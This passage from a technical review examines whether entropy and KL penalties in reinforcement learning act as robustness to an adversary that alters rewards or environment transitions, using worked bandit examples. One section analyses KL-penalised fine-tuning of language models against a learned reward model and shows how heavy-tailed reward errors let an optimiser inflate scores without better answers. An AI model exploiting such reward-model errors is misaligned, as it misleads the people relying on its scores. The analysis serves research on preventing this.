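By Gibbs' inequality, the divergence is zero only when $q = \pi$. The adversary therefore does best by copying the agent's policy, which leaves the agent with its original reward plus $\sigma$ times the policy's entropy. This is true of every policy, so the policy with the highest soft objective also has the highest worst-case reward.

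One can think of $q$ as a forecast of the agent's next action. Forecasters are often scored by log-loss, $-\ln q(a)$, which is large when the forecast gave the action $a$ that occurred a low probability. In the theorem, the agent receives the forecaster's log-loss as a bonus. Eysenbach and Levine credit Grünwald and Dawid (2004) with showing that maximizing entropy is equivalent to maximizing the log-loss of the best forecaster, and Ziebart and colleagues (2011) with the version in which the forecast depends on the state. Eysenbach and Levine added rewards. Ortega and Lee (2014) had already given a similar adversarial interpretation of a KL penalty, but only for single decisions.

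Eysenbach and Levine checked the theorem on ten randomly generated bandits, which are problems with a single state where the agent repeatedly picks an "arm", here one of five, and receives a noisy reward. They compared maximum-entropy learning with fictitious play, a standard method for solving zero-sum games in which each player repeatedly responds to the other's average past behaviour. They scored each policy by its expected reward under the worst reward function in the robust set, as a fraction of the best possible. Maximum-entropy learning converged to the best possible score. Fictitious play failed when it saw only the rewards of the arms it chose, but came close when it saw the rewards of all five.

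This test confirms that the algorithm finds the policy the theorem describes, and that an ordinary game-solving method can perform poorly with the same information. However, the adversary could choose only reward changes that the theorem already covers, so the test provides no evidence about other changes.

### A robust set that depends on the policy

Eysenbach and Levine's later paper gives a second version of the theorem, again with $\sigma = 1$. For finitely many actions, its robust set is

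$$\tilde{R}(\pi) = \Big\{\tilde r \;:\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \ln\sum_a \exp\big(r(s_t,a)-\tilde r(s_t,a)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon\Big\}.$$

The earlier set limits the adversary separately in every state, while this one limits only the total over the states the policy is expected to visit. The adversary can therefore take more reward away in one state if it gives enough back in another. It can also make unlimited changes in states the policy never reaches, which cannot hurt the agent. The new set contains the old one, so the guarantee covers more reward functions. But the new set depends on the policy, so the guarantees for two different policies cover different sets of reward functions.

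The worst expected reward in this set is lower than the soft objective by exactly $\varepsilon$. The two are therefore equal only at $\varepsilon = 0$, not for some positive $\varepsilon$ as stated in the theorem. The difference doesn't affect which policy is best if $\varepsilon$ is the same for all policies.

Eysenbach and Levine suggest the result may be useful when a reward function is learned from data or badly specified. The adversary then represents the designer's mistakes, and the guarantee holds as long as the true reward function is in the robust set.

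### When the worst case is better than the original

A two-armed bandit from the 2019 paper shows what is in the set. The arms pay 2 and 1. At $\sigma = 1$ the Boltzmann policy picks the better arm with probability 0.731 and the other with probability 0.269. The adversary copies these probabilities, so the worst-case rewards are

$$2 - \ln 0.731 = 2.31, \qquad 1 - \ln 0.269 = 2.31.$$

Both rewards are higher than the originals. The agent is guaranteed 2.31, but the best arm originally gave only 2, and the agent's policy has an expected reward of only 1.73 under the original rewards. The original reward function is not in the robust set. With finitely many actions, no probability exceeds 1, so $-\ln q$ is never negative and the adversary can never reduce a reward. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge this in an appendix, calling the reward functions in the set "easier" than the original.

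In the same appendix, they find to their surprise that raising $\sigma$ makes the set smaller. With more weight on entropy, the agent appears to be robust to fewer reward functions. In the bandit, the worst case rises from 2.31 at $\sigma = 1$ to 4.30 at $\sigma = 4$, although the policy earns less of the original reward.

### Using a KL penalty instead

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that these odd conclusions come from using entropy in the analysis. It replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty of $\sigma D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ for departing from a reference policy $\pi_0$. With a uniform reference policy and $n$ actions in every state, the only change is that the objective is lower by $\sigma\ln n$ per step, but this matters because the guarantee depends on the objective's exact value.

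Let $\Delta r = r - r'$ be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for an action, with a negative value for an increase. The KL robust set contains every change that satisfies the following condition in each state, where $\beta = 1/\sigma$:

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\exp\big(\beta\,\Delta r(a,s)\big) \;\le\; 1.$$

The proof is again short. Let $q(a) = \pi_0(a)\exp(\Delta r(a)/\sigma)$, so the condition requires $q$ to sum to at most one. Then

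$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta r] \;=\; \sigma D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \sigma\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)} \;\le\; \sigma D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

because Gibbs' inequality also holds when $q$ sums to less than one. No change in the set can therefore cost the agent more than the penalty that the objective has already subtracted.

Making no change satisfies the condition exactly, so the original reward function is now in the set. The adversary can also lower some rewards, as long as it raises others. In the bandit, the worst-case reward for each arm falls by $\ln 2$, from 2.31 to 1.62. The adversary takes 0.38 from the better arm and adds 0.62 to the worse one.

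| Policy | Original rewards | Worst case, entropy bonus | Worst case, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better arm | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Boltzmann, σ = 1 | 1.73 | 2.31 | 1.62 |
| Uniform | 1.50 | 2.19 | 1.50 |

The Boltzmann policy has the highest worst-case reward in both versions. With the KL penalty, it loses 0.27 under the original rewards and gains 0.31 in the worst case. An agent trained with this penalty would lose that gain if it always took the better arm when deployed.

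Eysenbach and Levine had already noted that adding the same constant to every reward function in a set does not change which policy has the best worst-case reward. The two sets differ only by such a constant, so both analyses give the same policy. The KL version is more informative about robustness because its set includes the reward the agent trained on.

It also reverses the surprising result about $\sigma$. The next table gives the guarantee for the bandit and two measures of what the adversary can do. The adversary can cut the reward for one arm by nearly $\sigma\ln 2$ if it raises the reward for the other enough, and smaller cuts require smaller increases.

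| σ | Probability of the better arm | Guaranteed reward | Limit on a cut to one arm | Rise in the other arm needed for a cut of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 1.83 | 0.17 | 0.169 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.62 | 0.69 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.562 | 1.53 | 2.77 | 0.103 |

As $\sigma$ rises, the adversary can make larger cuts and has to give back less, so the policy is robust to more reward functions, but its guarantee is lower. Even at a very large $\sigma$, the adversary must give back at least as much as it takes, averaged over the reference policy.

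### Indifference and the advantage function

At the worst-case rewards, both arms give 1.62, so the agent is indifferent between them and can't improve on the Boltzmann policy. But if the agent always took the better arm, the adversary would choose different rewards and reduce the agent's payoff to 1.31. Ortega and Lee pointed out this indifference for single decisions, and Brekelmans and colleagues extended it to problems with many steps.

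In a longer problem, the optimal policy for the KL penalty satisfies

$$\Delta r(a,s) \;=\; \sigma\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)} \;=\; Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the advantage function, which measures how much an action's value exceeds the state's value $V(s)$, where $V$ is the soft value with the KL penalty. The adversary reduces the reward for actions with a positive advantage and raises it for the others, until every action in the state is worth $V(s)$. Every stochastic policy has a worst-case change of the form $\sigma\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$, but only the optimal policy's change makes all actions in each state equally valuable. We can therefore test whether a policy is optimal by checking whether the adjusted action values are equal within each state.

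Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world, a small map on which the agent moves up, down, left or right. It earns 5 for reaching a reward pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. They trained policies with three values of $\sigma$ and calculated the worst-case change in reward for every move. In the square to the left of the goal, for example, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises it for moving up or down towards the water. The agent with the largest $\sigma$ was robust to the largest reductions but had the lowest objective value. The agent with the smallest $\sigma$ behaved almost deterministically. The adjusted values were equal across moves, as the theory predicts.

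In the grid world, the agent is protected against an adversary who lowers the reward for the right move while raising the rewards for wrong moves, but not against one who only cuts the reward for reaching the goal. The experiment did not test the policies on altered rewards.

### Other penalties and other sets

Other objectives besides entropy have such an interpretation. In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) consider any concave objective that depends on how often the agent takes each action in each state. They prove that its maximum equals the value of a game in which an adversary picks a reward function and incurs a penalty that depends on its choice. For soft actor-critic, the penalty rises exponentially as the adversary cuts rewards below their original values. The theorem also covers imitation learning, where the agent tries to match an expert's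 behaviour and may have no reward function.

Husain and colleagues find it striking that the policy that maximizes such an objective is always optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the adversary's chosen reward. For the entropy bonus this is a weak property. In the bandit, the adversary makes both arms worth the same, so every policy is optimal for those rewards, including the Boltzmann policy. The theorem also applies to other penalties, so having an adversarial interpretation is not a special advantage of entropy. Designers still have to ask whether the adversary implied by a penalty resembles the one they are worried about.

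According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Derman and colleagues (2021) specify the set of reward changes first and derive the penalty from it. For a KL penalty, their set limits how far each action's reward can fall separately, instead of through one condition that links all the actions. This set is smaller and has a different shape, but the worst case is the same.

The case for randomness depends strongly on the set of rewards the adversary can choose from. Suppose the designer of the two-armed bandit thinks that each reward could be too high by up to 0.5, independently of the other. The worst-case rewards are then 1.5 and 0.5. The penalty is 0.5 for every policy, so the best policy is always to take the better arm. If the designer instead thinks that the squares of the two errors add up to at most 4, the penalty is twice $\sqrt{\pi(1)^2+\pi(2)^2}$, and the best policy takes the better arm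 with probability 0.689. If the squares add up to at most 1, the best policy is deterministic again.

A penalty can even provide reward robustness while leaving the policy deterministic. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, a uniform reference policy, and a penalty based on squared probabilities in place of the KL divergence. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy always takes the first action. In the worst case, the adversary lowers that action's reward to 1.05 and raises the other's to 0.95, so the first action is still better. The policy is completely predictable, yet it has the same kind of guarantee as the Boltzmann policy. Robustness to changed rewards and unpredictability are therefore separate properties.

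### Whether the guarantee covers an opponent who predicts actions

The theorem's adversary tries to predict the agent, since its best strategy is to forecast the agent's action probabilities correctly. In the entropy version, a confident and correct forecast removes the agent's bonus but leaves the original reward intact. The bonus also depends only on how surprising an action is, not on the action's worth. In the hiding game, by contrast, an opponent who correctly predicts a search of L denies the agent 4, while correctly predicting a search of R denies it 1.

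We can test directly whether the opponent's moves are in the robust set. A designer who assumes that the opponent hides evenly trains the agent on rewards of 2 for L and 0.5 for R. If the opponent then hides in R, the rewards become 0 and 1. The reward for L has fallen by 2 and the reward for R has risen by 0.5, so under a uniform reference policy the average decrease is 0.75. Jensen's inequality states that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, which gives

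$$\tfrac12 e^{2/\sigma} + \tfrac12 e^{-0.5/\sigma} \;\ge\; e^{0.75/\sigma} \;>\; 1.$$

The opponent's move, hiding in R, exploits an agent who mostly searches L. It therefore lies outside the KL robust set for every $\sigma$, and the guarantee does not cover it. The same is true of any mixed strategy that hides in R more than half the time, including the opponent's minimax strategy. The set does include hiding in L when $\sigma$ is above about 0.76, but that move helps the agent.

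At $\sigma = 1$, the guaranteed reward within the set is 1.51, while the agent earns only 0.18 against an opponent who hides in R. A weaker guarantee does hold outside the set. For any change $\Delta r$ in a single state,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r'] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \sigma D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \sigma\ln\sum_a\pi_0(a)\exp\big(\Delta r(a)/\sigma\big).$$

The last term is the constant that must be added to every new reward to bring the rewards into the set. Here it reduces the guarantee from 1.51 to 0.12. The lower guarantee is correct, but it is well below the 0.5 that a uniform policy earns against the same opponent, who knows the policy.

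Choosing a different reference policy $\sigma$ does not solve the problem. By Jensen's inequality, any actual change to the rewards that stays within the KL robust set must raise their average under $\sigma$. The designer's expected rewards are the average of the rewards for the opponent's two moves, so if one move raises the average under $\sigma$, the other must lower it, and the set cannot contain both. The same argument applies to any game and any $\sigma$. If the agent trains on the average reward over an opponent's possible moves, and those moves change the rewards, the KL robust set cannot contain the rewards for every move.

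Eysenbach and Levine introduce their theorem with rock-paper-scissors, but even in that game an opponent can change the rewards in a way the theorem doesn't cover. Against an opponent who plays evenly, every move has an expected reward of 0. If the opponent always plays paper, the rewards for rock, paper and scissors become −1, 0 and 1. The decreases average zero, but the average of their exponentials at $\sigma = 1$ is 1.36, so this change is outside the set the theorem covers. The soft-optimal policy is still unexploitable because it is uniform, but this follows from the game's symmetry, not from the theorem.

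Maximum-entropy learning can do better if the designer gives it a more pessimistic reward. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any list of reward functions, some training reward makes the soft-optimal policy the best worst-case policy for that list. But they build that training reward from the optimal policy's probabilities, so the designer must already have solved the game. In the hiding game, for example, training rewards of $\ln 0.2$ and $\ln 0.8$ produce the minimax strategy at $\sigma = 1$.

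They also propose an approximate method that does not need the answer in advance. It looks for a training reward $r^*$ whose robust set contains every reward function $r'$ on the list, which requires

$$\sum_a \exp\big(r^*(a) - r'(a)\big) \;\le\; 1 \quad\text{for each } r',$$

and among these it picks the one with the highest soft value. In the hiding game, the list contains the rewards (4, 0) for an opponent in L and (0, 1) for an opponent in R. The method gives training rewards of about −0.45 and −0.01, and the resulting policy searches L with probability 0.392. It guarantees 0.61, compared with 0.5 for the uniform policy and 0.8 for the minimax strategy. Using the same method with $\sigma = 4$ raises the guarantee to 0.74, and it approaches 0.8 as $\sigma$ grows.

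Eysenbach and Levine tested the method on ten bandits, each with five arms and five random reward functions. On average, it reached 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, while a uniform policy reached 60%. A third approach, which picked the arm whose lowest reward across the five functions was highest, reached 56%. The method's advantage over the uniform policy comes from knowing the list of reward functions. In a game, this means knowing the opponent's possible moves and how each affects the agent's payoff. A designer who knew this could also compute the minimax strategy directly.

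### Protection against a wrong reward model

The theorems are more useful if the adversary represents mistakes in the reward function rather than an opponent. A designer may be unsure of the reward without expecting the worst. Eysenbach and Levine study an agent that repeats a task with the same policy until it produces the one right outcome, knowing only how probable each outcome is to be the right one. To minimise the expected number of attempts, the agent should produce each outcome with probability proportional to the square root of that probability. This is the soft-optimal policy at $\sigma = 1$ when the reward for each outcome is half the logarithm of its probability of being right.

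In the two-jar example, suppose the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8. The square-root rule opens the left jar two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. Choosing evenly takes 2 attempts, and so does opening the left jar 80% of the time. An agent that remembers its failures needs only 1.2 attempts on average and doesn't need to randomise.

Brekelmans and colleagues cite learning from human preferences as an application where the agent's uncertainty about the reward matters. Developers of language models commonly train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then fine-tune the language model to score well on it. They add a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original version, which serves as the reference policy $\pi_0$. In this setting, an action is a whole answer, $r$ is the reward model's score and $r'$ is the answer's true quality, so $\Delta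 r$ is the amount by which the score is too high.

The penalty does not aim to make the language model unpredictable. If the original model gives the same answer to a question 99% of the time, the penalty favours a fine-tuned model that is about as predictable. What it offers is protection against putting too much trust in the scores. From the inequality in the hiding game, the expected true quality is at least the value of the penalised objective minus

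$$\sigma\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\exp(\Delta r/\sigma)\big].$$

This term depends on the reward model's errors on the original model's answers. If those errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the term is $s^2/(2\sigma)$. With $s = 1$, it is 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$ and 5 at $\sigma = 0.1$, so a larger penalty protects better against errors of this kind.

Because of the exponential, a few very large errors can matter more than many small ones. Suppose all answers are equally good and have the same score, except for one worthless type that mistakenly scores 50 more than the rest. The original model gives this type of answer once in a million times. The optimal policy gives it almost every time at $\sigma = 1$, but only about 2% of the time at $\sigma = 5$. It gives it about half the time at $\sigma = 50/\ln 10^6$, or about 3.6.

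A penalty this strong also prevents real improvements. If one answer in a thousand is better than the rest by 5, and the reward model scores it correctly, the optimal policy gives such answers 13% of the time at $\sigma = 1$ but only 0.3% at $\sigma = 5$. The KL penalty reduces the influence of correct and mistaken high scores alike, in proportion to how rare the answers were in the original model.

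For some distributions of errors, no value of $\sigma$ is large enough. The guarantee requires the average of $\exp(\Delta r/\sigma)$ to be finite, which fails for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error greater than $x$ is $1/x^2$ for every $x$ above 1, and the errors are unrelated to true quality. Shifting 1% of the model's probability to answers with errors above 1,000 raises the average score by about 20 and adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence. Shifting the same 1% to answers with errors above one million raises the score by about 20,000 and adds 0.22 nats. Neither shift changes the true quality. The optimiser can therefore keep raising the penalised objective without improving the answers, whatever the value of $\sigma$.

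With normally distributed errors, the KL divergence needed to reach errors of size $x$ grows roughly as $x^2$, while the score grows only as $x$, so the penalty eventually outweighs any further gain in score. Real reward models have a highest possible score, so their errors cannot grow without limit. But if the highest scores are far above the typical ones and mostly mistaken, a moderate KL penalty can still fail in the same way.

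## Adversaries who change the environment

An adversary can change what the agent's actions do without changing the rewards, for instance by making a floor slippery or blocking a corridor. The agent then needs the policy that earns the most under the worst transition probabilities $\tilde p$ in a permitted set. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove that maximum-entropy learning maximizes a lower bound on this worst case. This result is weaker than their theorem about rewards, which gives the worst case exactly, and it requires training the agent on a different reward from the one the designer cares about.

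### The pessimistic reward

Suppose that an episode has $T$ steps and that every reward is positive. The agent trains in the original environment, with $\sigma = 1$, on the reward

$$\bar r(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\ln r(s,a) + H(s'|s,a),$$

where $H(s'|s,a)$ is the entropy of the next state. Eysenbach and Levine call this the pessimistic reward. The logarithm makes a low reward hurt more than a high one helps. The second term favours actions whose outcomes are already random, which they expect to make the policy harder to exploit. If the noise is the same everywhere, this term is a constant and the designer can ignore it.

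The proof turns a change in the environment into a change in the reward:

1. The probability of a trajectory in the changed environment is its original probability multiplied by $\tilde p/p$ at every step. The expected reward in the changed environment is therefore a weighted average over trajectories from the original one.
2. Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality twice gives
$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \;\ge\; \ln T + \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\frac1T\ln r_t - \ln\frac{p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{\tilde p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}\Big)\Big].$$
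3. The last term acts like a cut in the reward for each transition. The argument behind the reward theorem limits the total cut, and produces a bonus for the joint entropy of the action and the next state. This joint entropy is the policy's entropy plus the expected entropy of the next state.

The robust set contains every $\tilde p$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t \ln\sum_{a,s'}\frac{p(s'|s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'|s_t,a)}\Big] \le \varepsilon,$$

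where $\varepsilon$ is the adversary's budget. Making a likely transition rare uses up a lot of the budget.

According to the printed theorem, the worst case is at least $T\exp(\bar J(\pi))$, where $\bar J$ is the soft objective for the pessimistic reward. A simple example shows that this can't be right. In an environment with one state and two actions that each earn 1, no change to the transitions is possible. Over 10 steps every policy earns 10, or at most 16.9 with the entropy bonus, but the formula guarantees 10,240 for a policy that tosses a coin. The proof leaves out the budget when it replaces the constraint with a penalty. Putting it back gives

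$$\min_{\tilde p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \;\ge\; T\exp\big(\bar J(\pi)-\varepsilon\big).$$

In the example, the budget must be at least $10\ln 2$ to allow even the unchanged environment, and at that minimum the corrected bound is exactly 10. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar bound for another kind of entropy that does subtract the budget. If the budget is the same for every policy, the correction doesn't change which policy has the best bound.

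Multiplying the pessimistic objective by $T$ shows how much weight it puts on randomness. If the noise is the same everywhere, the agent maximizes the logarithm of the reward with an entropy coefficient of $T$. Suppose it chooses between rewards of 2 and 1 at each of 100 steps. The optimal policy takes the better action with probability only 0.502. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the agent becomes robust only when the entropy coefficient is relatively large.

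### How much the budget covers

Eysenbach and Levine also prove that the budget is at least as large as the policy's total expected entropy. They conclude that a designer can enlarge the robust set by raising $\sigma$, and that the target entropy in automatic tuning sets a minimum size for it. But a large budget is useful only if it covers changes that matter, and their worked example suggests that the minimum can be too small.

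In this example, states and actions are numbers between −10 and 10. The next state has a normal distribution with mean $As + Ba$ and standard deviation 1. The adversary shifts the mean by $\beta$ and raises the standard deviation to $\sqrt2$. At each step, this uses

$$\ln\iint\frac{p(s'|s,a)}{\tilde p(s'|s,a)}\,ds'\,da \;=\; \tfrac12\beta^2+\tfrac12\ln(8\pi)+\ln 20 \;\approx\; \tfrac12\beta^2+4.61$$

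nats of the budget. (Eysenbach and Levine have $\ln(8\sqrt\pi)$ as the middle term, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.) A budget of 5 nats per step therefore covers shifts of up to 0.89, and a budget of 6 covers shifts of up to 1.67. The reward in the example is $s^2$, so the agent would train on $(2/T)\ln|s|$.

The most random policy possible here has an entropy of $\ln 20$, or 3.00 nats per step. That is less than the 4.61 nats the adversary needs for the extra noise alone, so the lemma does not guarantee that the set contains any of these changes. The adversary also can't shift the mean without adding noise, because keeping the standard deviation at 1 would require an infinite budget if the state could be any number. Leaving the environment unchanged requires $\ln 400$, or 5.99 nats per step, so a budget of 5 allows some noisier environments but not the original one.

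The corrected guarantee also shrinks quickly as episodes get longer. Suppose the agent acts uniformly at random and the adversary adds noise without shifting the mean. The joint entropy of the action and next state is 4.41 nats per step, 0.19 less than the adversary's cost. Over 10 steps, the bound guarantees about 14% of $T$ times the geometric mean of the rewards, and over 100 steps, about four billionths.

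Solid obstacles are outside the robust set at any finite budget, because they make some transitions impossible, and $p/\tilde p$ is then infinite in any state where the agent could run into one. The same is true of a change in an object's mass if the simulator is deterministic, because the next state that used to be certain no longer occurs. Tests with obstacles and masses can therefore show that maximum-entropy learning helps in practice, but they don't test the theorem. Eysenbach and Levine also don't describe using the pessimistic reward in these tests.

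### Obstacles, masses and moved targets

In the first test, a simulated robot arm pushes a puck to a goal. Eysenbach and Levine trained the agents without obstacles and then placed three blocks, each 3 cm wide, across the direct route. Over 100 episodes from the same starting position, the maximum-entropy policy often got the puck around the blocks, while the ordinary policy almost always hit them. According to the appendix, both agents used the same code, with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 for one and 0.00001 for the other, so entropy is the likely cause of the difference. (The main text instead names a different algorithm, TD3, as the ordinary agent.)

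In a similar test, a robot had to press a button after its observations were changed so that the button seemed to be in a different place. The maximum-entropy agent had learned to press the button from several poses and again did better.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine found that adding noise to an ordinary deterministic policy did not have the same effect as maximum-entropy training. The agent had to cross a map from the top left to the bottom right and received a large penalty for entering certain regions. The maximum-entropy policy acted almost deterministically near these regions and more randomly in the second half of the route. When the researchers added an L-shaped obstacle, this policy often found a way around it, while the ordinary policy always collided with it. Adding Gaussian noise to the ordinary policy's actions let it get past the obstacle but also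 sent it into the penalized regions.

In another test on the pushing task, the puck jumped a set distance in a random direction 20 steps into the episode. Policies trained with different entropy coefficients all performed well without a jump, but only the policy with the largest coefficient still performed well when the jumps were larger.

Eysenbach and Levine also compared maximum-entropy learning with two methods designed for robustness, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, which train the agent against a second player that interferes with it. They tested each method on simulated walking and running robots whose masses differed from those in training. They trained each method five times and averaged the results of 30 episodes per run. With a large entropy coefficient, maximum-entropy learning was at least competitive with both methods, and it is simpler to implement.

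The entropy-trained agent used a newer base algorithm than the competing methods, which could explain some of its success. Eysenbach and Levine therefore gave the competing methods larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration noise. None of these changes made a significant difference overall, although PR-MDP with larger networks became the best method for a heavy hopping robot. Eysenbach and Levine did not test all the changes together, so the base algorithm may still have contributed.

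In the last test, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and an actual adversary searched for the worst position of the hole for each policy. The adversary was CMA-ES, an optimisation method that samples many candidates and gradually concentrates on the most promising ones. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved only slightly. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy still solved the task, and at larger distances neither did.

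### Many learned routes or unpredictability

These gains have two possible explanations. An agent that trains with randomness visits more situations and learns more ways to finish the task, which could help it even if it later acts deterministically. Alternatively, the agent's randomness during use may prevent an adversary from knowing which route to block. Eysenbach and Levine explain the gains mainly by the agent learning many routes, some of which still work after a disturbance. That leaves open whether the agent has to choose among them randomly.

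Unpredictability can't explain the results with changed masses or the displaced puck. The masses and the direction of the puck's displacement did not depend on the agent's policy, so there was no adversary to mislead. More likely, random actions during training had taught the agent to recover from unusual positions.

The obstacle test is harder to interpret. Suppose an agent has two equally good routes and cannot tell which one is blocked. If the block is equally likely to be on either route, the agent succeeds half the time whether it always takes the same route or tosses a coin. But if an adversary blocks the route the agent uses most, an agent that always takes the same route always fails, while one that tosses a coin still succeeds half the time. Eysenbach and Levine placed their blocks on the most direct route, so their test is closer to the adversarial case.

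If one route is better than the other, this becomes the hiding game. Suppose the better route is worth 4 and the other 1, and the adversary blocks one of them. Leaving the better route open has the same payoffs as hiding in L, so the minimax strategy again guarantees 0.8. A soft-optimal agent trained with both routes open takes the better route 95% of the time at $\sigma = 1$, so it guarantees only 0.05.

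In the peg test, the adversary knew how well each policy performed on average but not which random actions it would take. However, the agent may have succeeded through trial and error rather than unpredictability. The hole stayed in place for the whole episode, which lasted up to 200 steps and ended as soon as the peg was in. The agent could have found the hole by making small random movements, much as an agent that opens jars at random eventually finds the cookie.

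To separate these explanations, one could replace the trained policy with its mean action and search again for the worst position of the hole. If this deterministic version still succeeded, what the agent learned in training would be enough. If it failed, the agent would need randomness during use, either to search or to be unpredictable. Eysenbach and Levine do not report this comparison.

They also caution that their robust set differs from the sets other researchers use, such as all transition probabilities within a certain KL divergence of the original. Maximum-entropy learning may not protect against the worst case in these more standard sets. The pessimistic reward also requires an estimate of the next state's entropy, which is hard to obtain when the noise varies from state to state.

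### Planning for the worst case

Designers who can specify the possible changes can include them directly in the calculation. Mai and Jaillet, in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, do this because they consider soft-optimal policies sensitive to the transition probabilities, which the designer may have estimated badly. They keep the entropy bonus but replace the expected value of the next state with its lowest value over a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible transition probabilities:

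$$V(s)=\sigma\ln\sum_a\exp\left(\frac{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{q\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}q(s')V(s')}{\sigma}\right).$$

They prove that this update is still a contraction and that the optimal policy is still a Boltzmann policy, now based on worst-case values. The agent's guarantee is the same whether the agent or the adversary chooses first.

Suppose action A leads to a state worth 2 with an estimated probability of 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 0. Action B always earns 1.5. The true probability for A could be as low as 0.6, which would reduce A's expected value from 1.8 to 1.2. The table compares four policies, using $\sigma = 0.5$ for the soft ones.

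| Policy | Probability of A | Reward if the estimate is right | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| Soft | 0.646 | 1.69 | 1.31 |
| Soft, planning for the worst case | 0.354 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Ordinary, planning for the worst case | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The entropy bonus helps slightly because it makes the agent choose B some of the time. Planning for the worst case helps more. The policy with the highest guaranteed return is deterministic here, as it is whenever the adversary can choose the worst transitions separately for each state and action. Every action then has a fixed worst-case value, and no mixture of actions can beat the best one.

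Randomness can raise the guarantee when the adversary must make one choice that affects several actions, such as which of two roads to block. Mai and Jaillet also cover this case, if the set of possible transitions in each state is convex and compact. The adversary's best choice then depends on all the actions together, and finding it takes more computation, but still polynomial time.

Mai and Jaillet also bound how far errors in the values can change a soft policy. If the values are wrong by at most $\delta$, and the worst-case step is exact, no action's probability is off by more than $e^{2\delta/\sigma}-1$. For an error of 0.1, the bound is 0.22 at $\sigma = 1$. At $\sigma = 0.1$ it is above 1, which is uninformative because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A larger $\sigma$ therefore makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the values, because the policy depends less on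 them.

Experiments suggest that worst-case planning adds protection beyond that of regularisation alone. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of MPO, an algorithm that limits how far each new policy can move from the previous one. One was entropy-regularised, and the other also planned for the worst case. The second agent still acted only in the original environment, but at each update it calculated the next state under three variations, such as three lengths of a pole it had to balance, and used the lowest of the three states' values.

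The researchers then tested both agents on variations that were not in their training. The worst-case agent did better than the ordinary one on all nine control tasks and with a simulated robotic hand that had to turn a cube, especially when the cube was small. An agent that averaged over the three variations beat the ordinary one on eight of the nine tasks but did not outperform the worst-case agent. Giving the ordinary agent many more samples, and more varied ones, did not close the gap.

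The worst-case agent performed about as well or slightly better with the entropy term than without it. However, Mai and Jaillet describe the regularisation in this method as a penalty on the divergence between successive policies. Such a penalty doesn't necessarily keep the final policy random, so these results are only indirect evidence about an ordinary entropy bonus.

### State entropy

Policy entropy can be high even if the agent always follows roughly the same path. Ashlag and colleagues study state entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its time over all states. They argue that policy entropy mostly adds variation around one dominant route, whereas state entropy encourages the agent to use several good routes. A large obstacle can block the dominant route completely.

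The difference also appears in the adversaries that the two bonuses protect against. For policy entropy, the worst-case change in reward depends on how likely the agent is to take each action in a given state. For state entropy, it also depends on how often the agent visits the state, so the adversary uses information about the agent's behaviour as a whole. The corresponding robust set for changed environments is

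$$\sigma\ln\left(\frac1S\sum_s\Big(\frac{d(s)}{\tilde d(s)}\Big)^{1/\sigma}\right)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $S$ is the number of states, and $d(s)$ and $\tilde d(s)$ measure how often the agent visits state $s$ before and after the change. Leaving the environment unchanged costs nothing, so this set always contains the original. It still excludes an obstacle that makes a previously visited state unreachable. Adding policy entropy at the same $\sigma$ leaves the set unchanged but weakens the bound. Ashlag and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight, and they found that policy entropy often helped in practice.

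The agents were trained to cross an empty eight-by-eight grid, which was then changed in three ways. Each method used the largest entropy coefficient that reduced performance on the original grid by less than 5%. The training was repeated with 25 random seeds, and each policy was tested for 200 episodes. The state-entropy agents also had some policy entropy, which kept their training stable.

| Change to the grid | Policy entropy | State entropy |
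|---|---|---|
| One large wall in a random column | Much less successful than state entropy | Clearly the best |
| Seven scattered obstacles | Slightly the best | Close behind |
| Goal moved to a random square | Better than no entropy bonus | Best, especially when the goal moved far |

State entropy also did substantially better when Ashlag and colleagues put an obstacle in the pushing task. Policy entropy helped much less than Eysenbach and Levine's results would suggest, but Ashlag and colleagues used a different base algorithm, PPO, and put the blocks in different positions. Standard PPO rewards entropy only at the current step, so if they used it, the agent had no incentive to reach states that kept several routes open.

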